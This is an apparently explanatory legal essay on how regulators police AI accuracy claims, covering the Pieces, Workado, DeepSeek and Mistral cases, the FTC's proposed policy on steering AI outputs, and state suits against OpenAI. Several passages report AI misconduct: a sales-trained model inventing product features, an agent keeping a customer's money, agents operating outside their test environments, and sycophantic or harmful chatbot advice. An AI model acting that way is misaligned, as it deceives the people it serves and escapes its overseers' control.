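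Bankruptcy does not stop a state from enforcing its laws. Pennsylvania can continue to seek an injunction, and Kentucky can ask its court to set a penalty, although it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy. The greater problem is that the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so an order against Character Technologies may be of little use once another company runs the platform. But if the Emilie character continues to claim to be a doctor under the new owner, Pennsylvania can bring the same case against that owner for its own conduct. Kentucky can also pursue Shazeer and De Freitas, who are individual defendants and did not file for bankruptcy with the company. To make them pay, it would have to prove that they personally took part in the deception.

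## Enforcement over what companies say about accuracy: Pieces, Workado and DeepSeek

Kentucky will find it hard to prove that a phrase like "top priority" was false, because nobody can measure it. If a company advertises an error rate, however, a regulator can ask how the company arrived at it and compare it with test results. In cases against AI companies whose systems produce false outputs, regulators have most often challenged what the company told customers about how often its system errs, or what it left out. They don't have to show that any particular output broke the law.

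Texas acted against Pieces, which sells hospital software, over its accuracy claims in 2024, and the FTC did the same with Workado, which sells AI-detection software, in 2025. Italy's competition authority dealt with DeepSeek, a chatbot company that had told its users too little about the accuracy of its chatbot's answers.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital records. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the company's promise that the software writes clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000.

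In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office had concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety, but it did not publish a rate of its own. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate.

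The figure still matters after a hospital has bought the software. If managers believe severe errors almost never happen, they may let staff stop checking the summaries against the records, and then nobody catches the errors that do occur.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At the company's advertised rate of at most one severe error per 100,000 summaries, these would contain about 54 severe errors at most. But that number depends on what Pieces counts as severe. Suppose one summary in a hundred contains some kind of error, and Pieces classes fewer than one in a thousand of those errors as severe. The advertised rate would be true, but hospitals would still receive 10,000 faulty summaries in every million. Leaving out a patient's allergy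 might not count as a hallucination at all, because the software had not invented anything.

The figure also depends on who checks. If a company counts only the errors that busy nurses report, and they report one in five, then 54 reported errors mean 270 real ones. Reviewers could instead compare summaries with the patients' records, but to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A company could have software pick out suspicious summaries for people to read, but the count would then omit every error the software missed.

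If Pieces advertises a rate, the settlement requires it to explain clearly what the rate means and how it calculated the figure, or to have an independent auditor substantiate it. State AG Report adds that Pieces must disclose any known risk of error in its marketing. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces does not seem to have paid any.

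### A detector that did little better than a coin

Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed more than 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the tool only 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content, where random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

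The FTC says the gap arose because the detector's model was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado told customers it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector may have worked well on student essays and badly on the web pages that many customers wanted to check. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the seller also states what material it tested.

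If a website owner checked 1,000 articles, a detector with 98 per cent accuracy would give about 20 wrong verdicts, while one with 53 per cent accuracy would give about 470. Some of those 470 would lead her to accuse a human writer of handing in AI text. Each wrong verdict is a false output, but the FTC did not have to decide whether any of them was unlawful, because the advertised accuracy claim was enough for its case.

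Workado settled with the FTC under an order that bars it from advertising the accuracy or efficacy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the FTC's final approval of the order to 28 August 2025 and describes the order as another step in the agency's campaign against misleading AI advertising.

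### Evidence before the advertisement

The order applies the rule that a seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC has enforced this rule since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained that consumers take such a claim to mean that the seller has evidence for it. A seller without evidence therefore misleads them, even if the claim turns out to be true. A seller that claims a particular kind of support, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that support. In other cases, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

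This rule is much stricter on the seller than *Derry v Peek*, in which the directors' honest belief was a complete defence to fraud. If Workado's managers sincerely believed the 98 per cent figure but had never tested it on ordinary web pages, they still had no reasonable basis for it. Like negligence, the rule looks at the seller's conduct, but only at what evidence the seller had when it made the claim. It also makes the regulator's task easier. A customer suing in negligence has to find out how a company tested its chatbot, whereas the FTC can ask an advertiser for its evidence and then only has to show that it is inadequate.

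It is less clear what evidence an AI company needs. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring, another law firm, describes the standards as unsettled but expects them to require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

Suppose the washing-machine shop wanted to advertise that its chatbot answered 98 per cent of warranty questions correctly. If the chatbot got 20 answers wrong in a test of 1,000 realistic questions, its true accuracy would probably lie between 97 and 99 per cent. That result would support the claim reasonably well, at least until the developer changed the model.

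### What DeepSeek left out

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and said it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The Italian competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, had no accuracy claim to test. In April 2025 it opened a case over what DeepSeek had failed to tell users. AGCM received no confirmation that its notice of the case had reached the two DeepSeek companies, so it published the notice in its bulletin in June.

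In that notice, AGCM objected that the only warning in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", and that it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home page, sign-up page and log-in page carried no warning about hallucinations. DeepSeek's terms of use stated that outputs "may contain errors or omissions", but they were also in English, and users could reach them only by scrolling to the bottom of the home page and clicking a link.

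AGCM argued that DeepSeek had misled consumers by omission. Italy's Consumer Code implements the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under the Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it omits, or presents unclearly, information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and this is likely to change what the consumer decides. AGCM argued that consumers needed to know about the risk of hallucination to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors, a choice that counts as a commercial decision even when the service is free. It added that users who trusted the chatbot completely might make decisions about their health or money based on its answers.

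The argument about competitors is the weaker of the two. Other companies' chatbots also make things up, so a user who learned that DeepSeek's chatbot does this would have little reason to switch. She might check its answers more often or stop using chatbots for serious questions, which supports AGCM's point about later decisions. But the Directive covers decisions about buying and using products, and deciding to ignore chest pain after reading a chatbot's answer does not easily fit that description.

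DeepSeek replied that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It also described how it improved its training data and let its models consult outside sources (AGCM, 2025). The Hangzhou court had treated similar measures as evidence of reasonable care. In Italy they were largely irrelevant, because AGCM's complaint was that users did not know about the risk.

DeepSeek then offered commitments, which AGCM made binding. AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025) contains the full text. DeepSeek promised four things:

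1. A permanent notice in Italian under the box where users type. In English it would read: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." The same warning would appear on the sign-up page.
2. A further notice at the end of answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, telling users to check that answer.
3. An Italian translation of its terms of use, with links from the sign-up page and the permanent notice.
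4. Training for its staff in Italian consumer law, and technical work to reduce hallucinations. The technical work includes removing unreliable training data, penalising invented answers during training, and favouring authoritative sources when the model searches the web.

AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 without finding an infringement. The decision appeared in its bulletin on 5 January, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination' risks* (2026). DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, which have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if the breaches are repeated.

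AGCM stated in the decision that the information measures alone were enough to answer its complaint, and it welcomed the technical work as an extra. DeepSeek did not state its current hallucination rate or set a target, so AGCM would find it hard to prove a breach of the promise of technical work unless the company did nothing. The warnings are much easier to enforce because an official can check for them on the website.

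The wording AGCM rejected is close to part of the notice the Hangzhou court accepted. The Hangzhou developer also told users that content was "for reference only", but in their own language, and it asked them to check carefully. AGCM likewise gave weight to the new instruction to check, the word "always" and the plain mention of inaccuracies.

AGCM also had to defend its jurisdiction over the case. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, claimed the matter under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, because it considered that DeepSeek works like a search engine and passes on information from the web. AGCM replied that the search function is optional. To support its argument, its officials typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that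 it was well and asked how the user was. Google made an argument similar to AGCOM's before the Munich court, saying that its AI summaries only present other people's information. The court's view of the summaries was closer to AGCM's description of a model composing its own text.

### Mistral, Nova AI and Use AI

AGCM reached a similar result with Mistral, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat. Mistral argued that AI hallucinations were common knowledge and that its help centre had a page about them. The Hamm judges rejected a similar argument from the cosmetic clinic, but AGCM did not have to rule on Mistral's because the company offered commitments. In its decision of 17 February, AGCM (2026) accepted a permanent notice in Italian that Le Chat can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Mistral also agreed to translate its terms and its entire website, but it did not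 promise to reduce errors.

A third case concerned Nova AI, an app that gives users access to several companies' chatbots. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) reports that this case also closed with commitments and no finding of infringement. Nova AI had to explain that it only provides an interface and does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. This helps users know whose answer they are reading, but not whether it is right.

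In November 2026 AGCM opened a case against Use AI, which sells a single subscription to models including GPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*, the authority is questioning the company's information about hallucinations, how its trial offer turns into a monthly subscription, and whether it obstructs customers who want to withdraw within 14 days. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also covered an October case against the music generator Suno, which is about contract terms, not accuracy.

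The first three cases ended in commitments, so no judge has considered whether a weak hallucination warning is a misleading omission. A company that stood to lose more than the cost of adding a banner might contest the point, perhaps with Mistral's argument about common knowledge.

### Whether warnings change what users believe

AGCM accepted the new notices because of their wording, language and visibility, but its published decisions cite no test of whether the notices change users' behaviour. Research on warnings gives some reason to doubt that they do. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a disclaimer works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant to their decision. When the same notice appears under every answer, people may come to ignore it. They may even take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and trust the system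 more.

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this more directly in a randomised online experiment with 400 people, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes in its survey of research. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw the advice with a permanent disclaimer, some saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and others saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

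Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and users believe 95 per cent of what it tells them, whether right or wrong. On average, they accept 9.5 wrong answers and reject 4.5 right ones. If a general warning lowers their trust in every answer equally, to 85 per cent, they accept 8.5 wrong answers and reject 13.5 right ones. The warning prevents one mistake but leads users to reject nine more correct answers. It would do better if users checked answers instead of disbelieving them, as the Italian notices ask them to do. But checking takes time, and people often ask a chatbot to avoid looking things up.

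Warnings about a particular answer seem more useful. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that participants were less likely to agree with an AI search engine when its answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Their own answers also became more accurate, although they still believed some of the search engine's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

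DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is a partial solution. It appears where a mistake could do the most harm, but a question's subject is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. A chatbot will usually be right about the normal dose of a common painkiller and may well be wrong about a small college's campuses. Since larger models have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty, a regulator could ask a developer to show stronger warnings when those signals indicate high uncertainty and fewer when they indicate low uncertainty. The developer would have to prove that the warnings tracked real errors, which would again require testing.

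These experiments measured people's answers to set questions over a short period, so they cannot show how people respond to a notice they have seen under a chat window every day for a year. AGCM could find out by asking DeepSeek to show different notices to randomly chosen groups of users and record how often each group opened a source.

### Complying by promising less

Cases about accuracy claims appeal to regulators because they are easy to prove. The FTC could compare two numbers, and AGCM relied mainly on screenshots. Neither had to show that a customer had lost money or that an employee had lied. A settlement can also correct a claim that thousands of buyers have read, rather than a single answer, as in a lawsuit like Moffatt's.

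The drawback of this enforcement is that a company can usually comply by changing only what it says. Workado could delete "98 percent" and sell the same detector, and Pieces could stop publishing a hallucination rate. Texas would have had no figure to challenge from a competitor that had never measured its errors, or had measured them and not published the results, even if that competitor's software was worse. Enforcement may therefore discourage companies from publishing error rates. Hospitals can partly protect themselves by demanding test results before signing a contract, but someone using a free chatbot cannot.

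The Italian approach makes it harder for companies to say nothing about errors, but they can comply by putting a one-sentence notice in the right place. Mistral did so without committing to make Le Chat more accurate. Such a notice is also too general to serve AGCM's purpose of letting users make an informed choice between DeepSeek and its competitors. If every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes, users can't tell from the notices which one makes fewer. To compare chatbots, they would need error rates from comparable tests, with an explanation of what counted as an error, much as Texas required of Pieces.

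A standard notice could also make it harder for a customer to win a later lawsuit. OpenAI's repeated warnings helped it defeat Walters, and a developer that has displayed a regulator's preferred wording will have a good argument that a reasonable user would have checked the output. The notice would help the washing-machine shop less, because an accurate notice about its chatbot does not correct a false statement about its warranty.

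## The US Federal Trade Commission's line between steering and error

The case against Workado required only a comparison between the accuracy the company advertised and the accuracy a test had found. In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its ban on deception to a developer's purpose in building its system, which is much harder to measure.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it, according to the FTC's announcement. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to issue the statement and explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

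The FTC took comments until 31 July and appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind anyone. According to the law firm BCLP (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. It tells companies which cases the FTC intends to bring, but courts decide for themselves whether the FTC has read section 5 correctly.

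### How a true answer can deceive

The FTC starts from the view that AI companies promise the public, openly and by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that current technology and budgets allow. It quotes marketing phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the FTC also infers this promise from the nature of the product, because companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information.

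The FTC cites a figure that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. According to PYMNTS, the FTC concludes that consumers "have no basis to believe" that AI systems aim at outputs distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives. A developer that secretly steers its system towards such an objective therefore misleads them. The FTC's examples include training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question, and changing outputs because of political pressure or to avoid liability under a state law.

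In this theory, the false statement is the implied claim about the system's purpose. Suppose a shopper asks a general assistant to recommend a washing machine, and the developer has secretly trained it to favour a manufacturer that pays. Everything the assistant says about the machine could be correct, but the shopper is still mistaken about something important, because she thinks the assistant chose it for her benefit.

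The FTC has used similar reasoning in cases that didn't involve AI. In 2020 it acted against LendEDU, a website that called its student loan rankings objective while selling lenders higher positions, and LendEDU settled for $350,000. The new theory is most convincing for hidden payments like these, although most of the FTC's examples concern ideology. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, gives the theory some support, arguing that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people use them for financial, legal and medical questions.

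The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. A developer can also avoid liability by telling users that its system puts another aim first. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the developer cannot hide this notice in its terms of service, and the notice must be more prominent the more that aim conflicts with what users expect.

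### Why a hallucination alone is not a violation

The FTC distinguishes steering from errors caused by technological limits, because a system built to give the best answer can still give a wrong one. A hallucination therefore does not break a promise to aim for the best answer. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that, in the FTC's view, hallucinations do not raise section 5 concerns "in and of themselves".

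That qualification allows cases about how often a system hallucinates. A developer that advertises one false answer in a hundred when its own tests show ten has made an ordinary false claim about its product. The FTC also reaffirms that sellers need evidence for such claims. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office until January 2021, supports this part of the proposal.

The exception should not protect the shop whose chatbot promised a five-year warranty. The FTC's proposal covers what companies that market AI systems imply about those systems. The shop's claim is about a washing machine and is false regardless of the chatbot's objective, so the 1983 deception test still applies. A lawyer for the shop would probably cite the FTC's words about hallucinations anyway, but the FTC could rule out that defense by adding a sentence to the final version.

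### Purpose in a test that needs no intent

The deception test does not require intent, and the FTC repeats that a company's motive is irrelevant. Yet *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, quotes part of the FTC's test as whether the developer built the system "to intentionally produce a worse output" to serve some other aim. Under this theory, if two assistants gave the same misleading answer, one by accident and one by design, only the developer of the second would have broken the law.

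The two positions are compatible if the company has made a claim about purpose. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying it was to expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held that they had misstated a fact, because, as Lord Justice Bowen put it, the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Similarly, the FTC would have to prove what a developer had designed its system to do, because that determines whether the implied promise was false. It would not have to prove that the developer knew its marketing was misleading or wanted to harm anyone.

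Proving steering would be harder for the FTC than its case against Workado was, because it would need the developer's instructions to human raters, its choice of rewards, and its internal messages about why it changed the model. The FTC can demand these in an investigation, but a customer reading the answer sees none of them. An effects-based standard is convenient largely because it doesn't require such evidence.

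Even with the evidence, steering can be hard to tell from error. ZwillGen points out that a model's hallucination rate is partly a design choice, because the developer decides how confident the model must be before it answers. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 700 questions and a 60 per cent chance on each of 300 harder ones. If it answers all of them, it gets about 155 wrong. If the developer sets it to answer "I don't know" to the 300 harder ones, it gets about 35 wrong.

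A developer might choose the first setting because users dislike unanswered questions. That setting would produce about 120 extra false answers, but also 180 extra correct ones. One could describe the false answers as technological errors or as something the developer accepted to keep subscribers. Many users might prefer that setting, so it isn't obvious which output is "worse".

Deception that a model learns from its training is also hard to classify. El and Zou rewarded their model for winning customers, and it sometimes invented product features. The FTC's theory fits such cases better than fraud law does, since a developer that trains only for sales has chosen an objective other than helping the user. But if a court read "intentionally" strictly, the developer could argue that it intended to increase sales, not to make the model's answers worse.

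### Whether users hear a promise

Several replies dispute that consumers receive the implied promise. Sayyed argues that the FTC's 1983 letter requires outside evidence, such as surveys, when an implied claim is not evident from the words. He regards "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, meaning exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. He also objects to combining different companies' slogans into a single industry-wide promise. He adds that the 90 per cent figure shows only that people rely on AI answers, which they might do while expecting the developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

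The FTC has a partial answer. American courts let it infer a reasonably clear implied claim from an advertisement alone, as an appeals court did in 1992 when Kraft challenged a ruling about the calcium in its cheese slices. The FTC hardly needs a survey to show that people who ask a question expect the reply to be an attempt to answer it. It does need evidence for its further claim that users expect no ideological slant. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data. They find this odd because the agency requires advertisers to substantiate their claims.

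The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, cites the companies' own warnings to argue that a reasonable consumer would expect neither perfect accuracy nor complete neutrality. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. This argument is strong against a complaint about errors but weak against one about steering, because a warning about errors does not disclose steering, just as a financial adviser who admits that her forecasts may be wrong has not told her clients that a fund pays her to recommend it.

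Sayyed also questions whether the promise is material. The 1983 letter calls for "special caution" with implied claims that carry no presumption of materiality, and he thinks the FTC has presumed materiality for an entire industry. A hidden payment would probably matter to most shoppers, but a slant in a few answers on contested subjects might not affect anyone's choice of assistant. He suggests that the FTC first use its power to order companies to supply information, so that it can find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the supposed steering happens.

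### Who decides which answer is best

To find that a developer has made an answer worse, the FTC must have some idea of the better answer. The three groups argue that this would make the government a judge of truth. They compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers implicitly promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a prominent warning. They think the newspaper policy would plainly violate the First Amendment and that AI outputs deserve the same protection. The court in the Character.AI case left open whether AI outputs do.

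They also argue that there is no unaltered model for a developer to return to. A model that has completed only its first stage of training is unsuitable for many tasks, and developers must make judgements when they choose which answers to reward.

ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong, and no test could use them to show that a developer had steered its model. ZwillGen adds that deliberate adjustment can improve accuracy. Early facial recognition worked well on white men and worse on other people until developers changed the training data. The FTC nevertheless presents "so-called 'equity'" as an aim that competes with accuracy.

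The FTC's choice of examples makes these worries more serious. Sayyed observes that the examples all point in one political direction, and that the FTC exempts certain refusals without analyzing what consumers expect. When a model refuses a request for an undisclosed safety reason, the user also doesn't get what she asked for. The three groups mention Grok, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and say that the FTC has never investigated its developer over such changes. They think a future commission could use the same theory against what a model says about climate science or vaccines.

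Sayyed suggests that the FTC could keep the useful part of the theory by limiting it to things anyone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to use. A washing-machine recommendation that someone had secretly paid for could still be deceptive if the company called its recommendations independent, but a list of influential Americans would be outside the FTC's reach.

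The three groups would rather see developers disclose facts, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. This would avoid forcing a company to describe its own values in the government's terms. It would not reveal everything, though, because a developer can also train a preference into the model without mentioning it in the system prompt.

### Colorado and the claim to override state law

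The FTC argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5, so federal law overrides it. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state revised in May 2026. From January 2027 the Act will cover systems that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The FTC worries that a developer might make its outputs less accurate to avoid liability for discriminatory results, and hide the loss of accuracy.

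According to the three groups, the Act requires developers to provide documentation and businesses that use the systems to notify the people affected. They say it also divides responsibility for discrimination that state law already forbids, so it is inaccurate to say that the Act requires companies to suppress accuracy. ICLE shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with section 5 as well.

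Sayyed's reply is the most effective because it uses the FTC's own reasoning. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company in Colorado can adjust its system as the state requires, tell users it has done so, and obey both laws.

The FTC may also lack the authority to settle the matter this way. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against Comcast that tried to enforce principles from one of the agency's policy statements. The court held that such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The FTC could instead make a binding rule through a formal process with hearings and court review, but the three groups doubt that Congress has given it the power to override state AI laws even by that route. They and Sayyed accept the narrower claim that obeying a state law is no defence for a company that deceives its customers.

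### From Rytr to a company's own agents

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was previously more reluctant to use section 5 against AI developers. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews from very little input. The complaint alleged that the reviews included specific details the user had never supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. Rytr agreed to stop selling the review-writing service.

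Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts his argument that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. Ferguson also objected to penalising the maker of a tool with many uses just because other people might use it to deceive. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC had set the order aside.

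Ferguson seems less patient in his 2026 proposal, since he presumes what consumers expect before the FTC has gathered complaints. The difference is partly legal, because deception, unlike unfairness, does not require injury. The cases also differ in who is misled, since Rytr's customers knew they were buying invented reviews, whereas a developer that secretly steers its assistant misleads its own users. But in the Rytr case Ferguson also wanted to give the AI industry "space to realize its full potential", and a vague theory about undisclosed objectives gives it less space.

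On 25 September 2026, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He also accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to escape liability. This is close to his view of Rytr, because in both cases he holds the person who uses the tool responsible for the result.

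The comparison works best when the agent has followed an instruction. Nobody told Opus 4.6 to promise a customer $3.50 and then keep the money, but a business that used the model could still be responsible under the deception test. Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

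Five days later, news broke that the FTC was investigating AI companies. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI safety. The FTC is reportedly examining safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments, including one that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

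None of this concerns hallucinated answers or ideological steering. If a company had told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment, and they could, the FTC would have an ordinary false-claim case. The FTC might use the White House accord in the same way, since a company that publicly promises safeguards and does not provide them may be deceiving its customers.

### What the FTC can obtain

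In a first deception case, the FTC can seek an order through its own administrative process or an injunction from a federal court. It does not have to prove what the company knew, but it usually cannot get a fine. Section 5 is so broad that a company may not know in advance that a practice is illegal, so Congress mostly reserved fines for companies that break a specific rule or order, or that knowingly do something the FTC has already condemned.

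| Situation | What the FTC must prove about knowledge | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| First deception case | Nothing | An order or injunction to stop |
| Claim for refunds after a final administrative order | A reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds or damages for consumers |
| Breach of a specific FTC rule | For fines, that the company knew or should have known the rule banned the practice; for refunds, nothing | Fines and refunds |
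| Practice the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against another company | The company actually knew the practice was unlawful | Fines |
| Breach of an order against the same company | Nothing | Fines |

The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a developer under an order misled 1,000 users and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $53 million, though courts consider factors such as good faith and ability to pay when setting the amount.

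The fourth situation in the table has so far been of little use against AI companies because it requires a contested decision, and the FTC's settlement with Workado does not count as one. A competitor that knows about the settlement and makes the same kind of unsupported claim still faces no fine for a first offence. The proposed policy statement would not change this, because it is not a rule. However, a specific rule has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024, so a business that knowingly buys fake reviews of its products can be fined for a first offence.

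The FTC sometimes obtains money in a first case through a settlement. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle claims that it had no evidence its service performed like a human lawyer. A company may settle to avoid years of litigation, but the FTC's bargaining position depends partly on what it could win in court.

The line between steering and error matters a great deal for refunds. A developer whose model sometimes invented facts despite sensible testing could easily argue that a reasonable person would have seen nothing dishonest in its conduct, but one that secretly sold recommendations would struggle to argue this. Even in a clear case of steering, a refund order may be worth nothing to people who used a free assistant, because they have no purchase price to recover.

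## State lawsuits against OpenAI over what ChatGPT says

State attorneys general can often seek a fine for a company's first deceptive practice, which the FTC usually cannot. In 2026 eleven states sued OpenAI, relying largely on their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit on 14 October. Texas also sued in October, and California in November. By early December no court was known to have decided whether any of the allegations were true.

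Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits of 14 October share lawyers and long identical passages. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the attorneys general filed separately because they want local juries to hear the cases. Juries and judges in different states could therefore reach different conclusions about the same advertisement.

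### What the states object to

The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. Bernard and Hendrix found a parallel claim in the October suits, that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, sets prices for a family tamale business and diagnoses mechanical faults. Florida objects that they do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

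As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites an international study in which about 45 per cent of chatbots' answers about the news had significant problems. Florida overstates this finding by describing all of these problems as errors. They also included poor sourcing, and about 20 per cent of all the answers had major inaccuracies.

Other allegations concern the outputs themselves. Florida quotes ChatGPT telling a user who wanted tax help, "You do NOT need a CPA" (a certified public accountant). It also describes an experiment in which two people reported very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and ChatGPT told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Florida also repeats an allegation from a lawsuit by a Texas teenager's parents that he died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him two drugs were safe to take together.

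The states also blame OpenAI's design choices for such outputs. Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to imitate human conversation, set it to remember by default what users told it, and did not verify users' ages. Several states object to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to the Miami Herald, Florida's theory is that OpenAI engineered this tendency because longer conversations produce more data and make users more likely to buy subscriptions.

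A single piece of bad tax advice could support all of these complaints. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to confirm that she doesn't need an accountant, and it wrongly agrees. The state could point to the advertisement that led her to trust ChatGPT, the false answer, or the training that made agreement likely. The advertisement is public and the answer is in her chat history, but OpenAI holds the training records.

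### How the allegations become legal claims

Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's five counts as a guide to the theories in the other consumer protection suits.

| What Arizona alleges | Legal basis | Conduct behind it |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and App Store ratings | Deception | The company's own claims |
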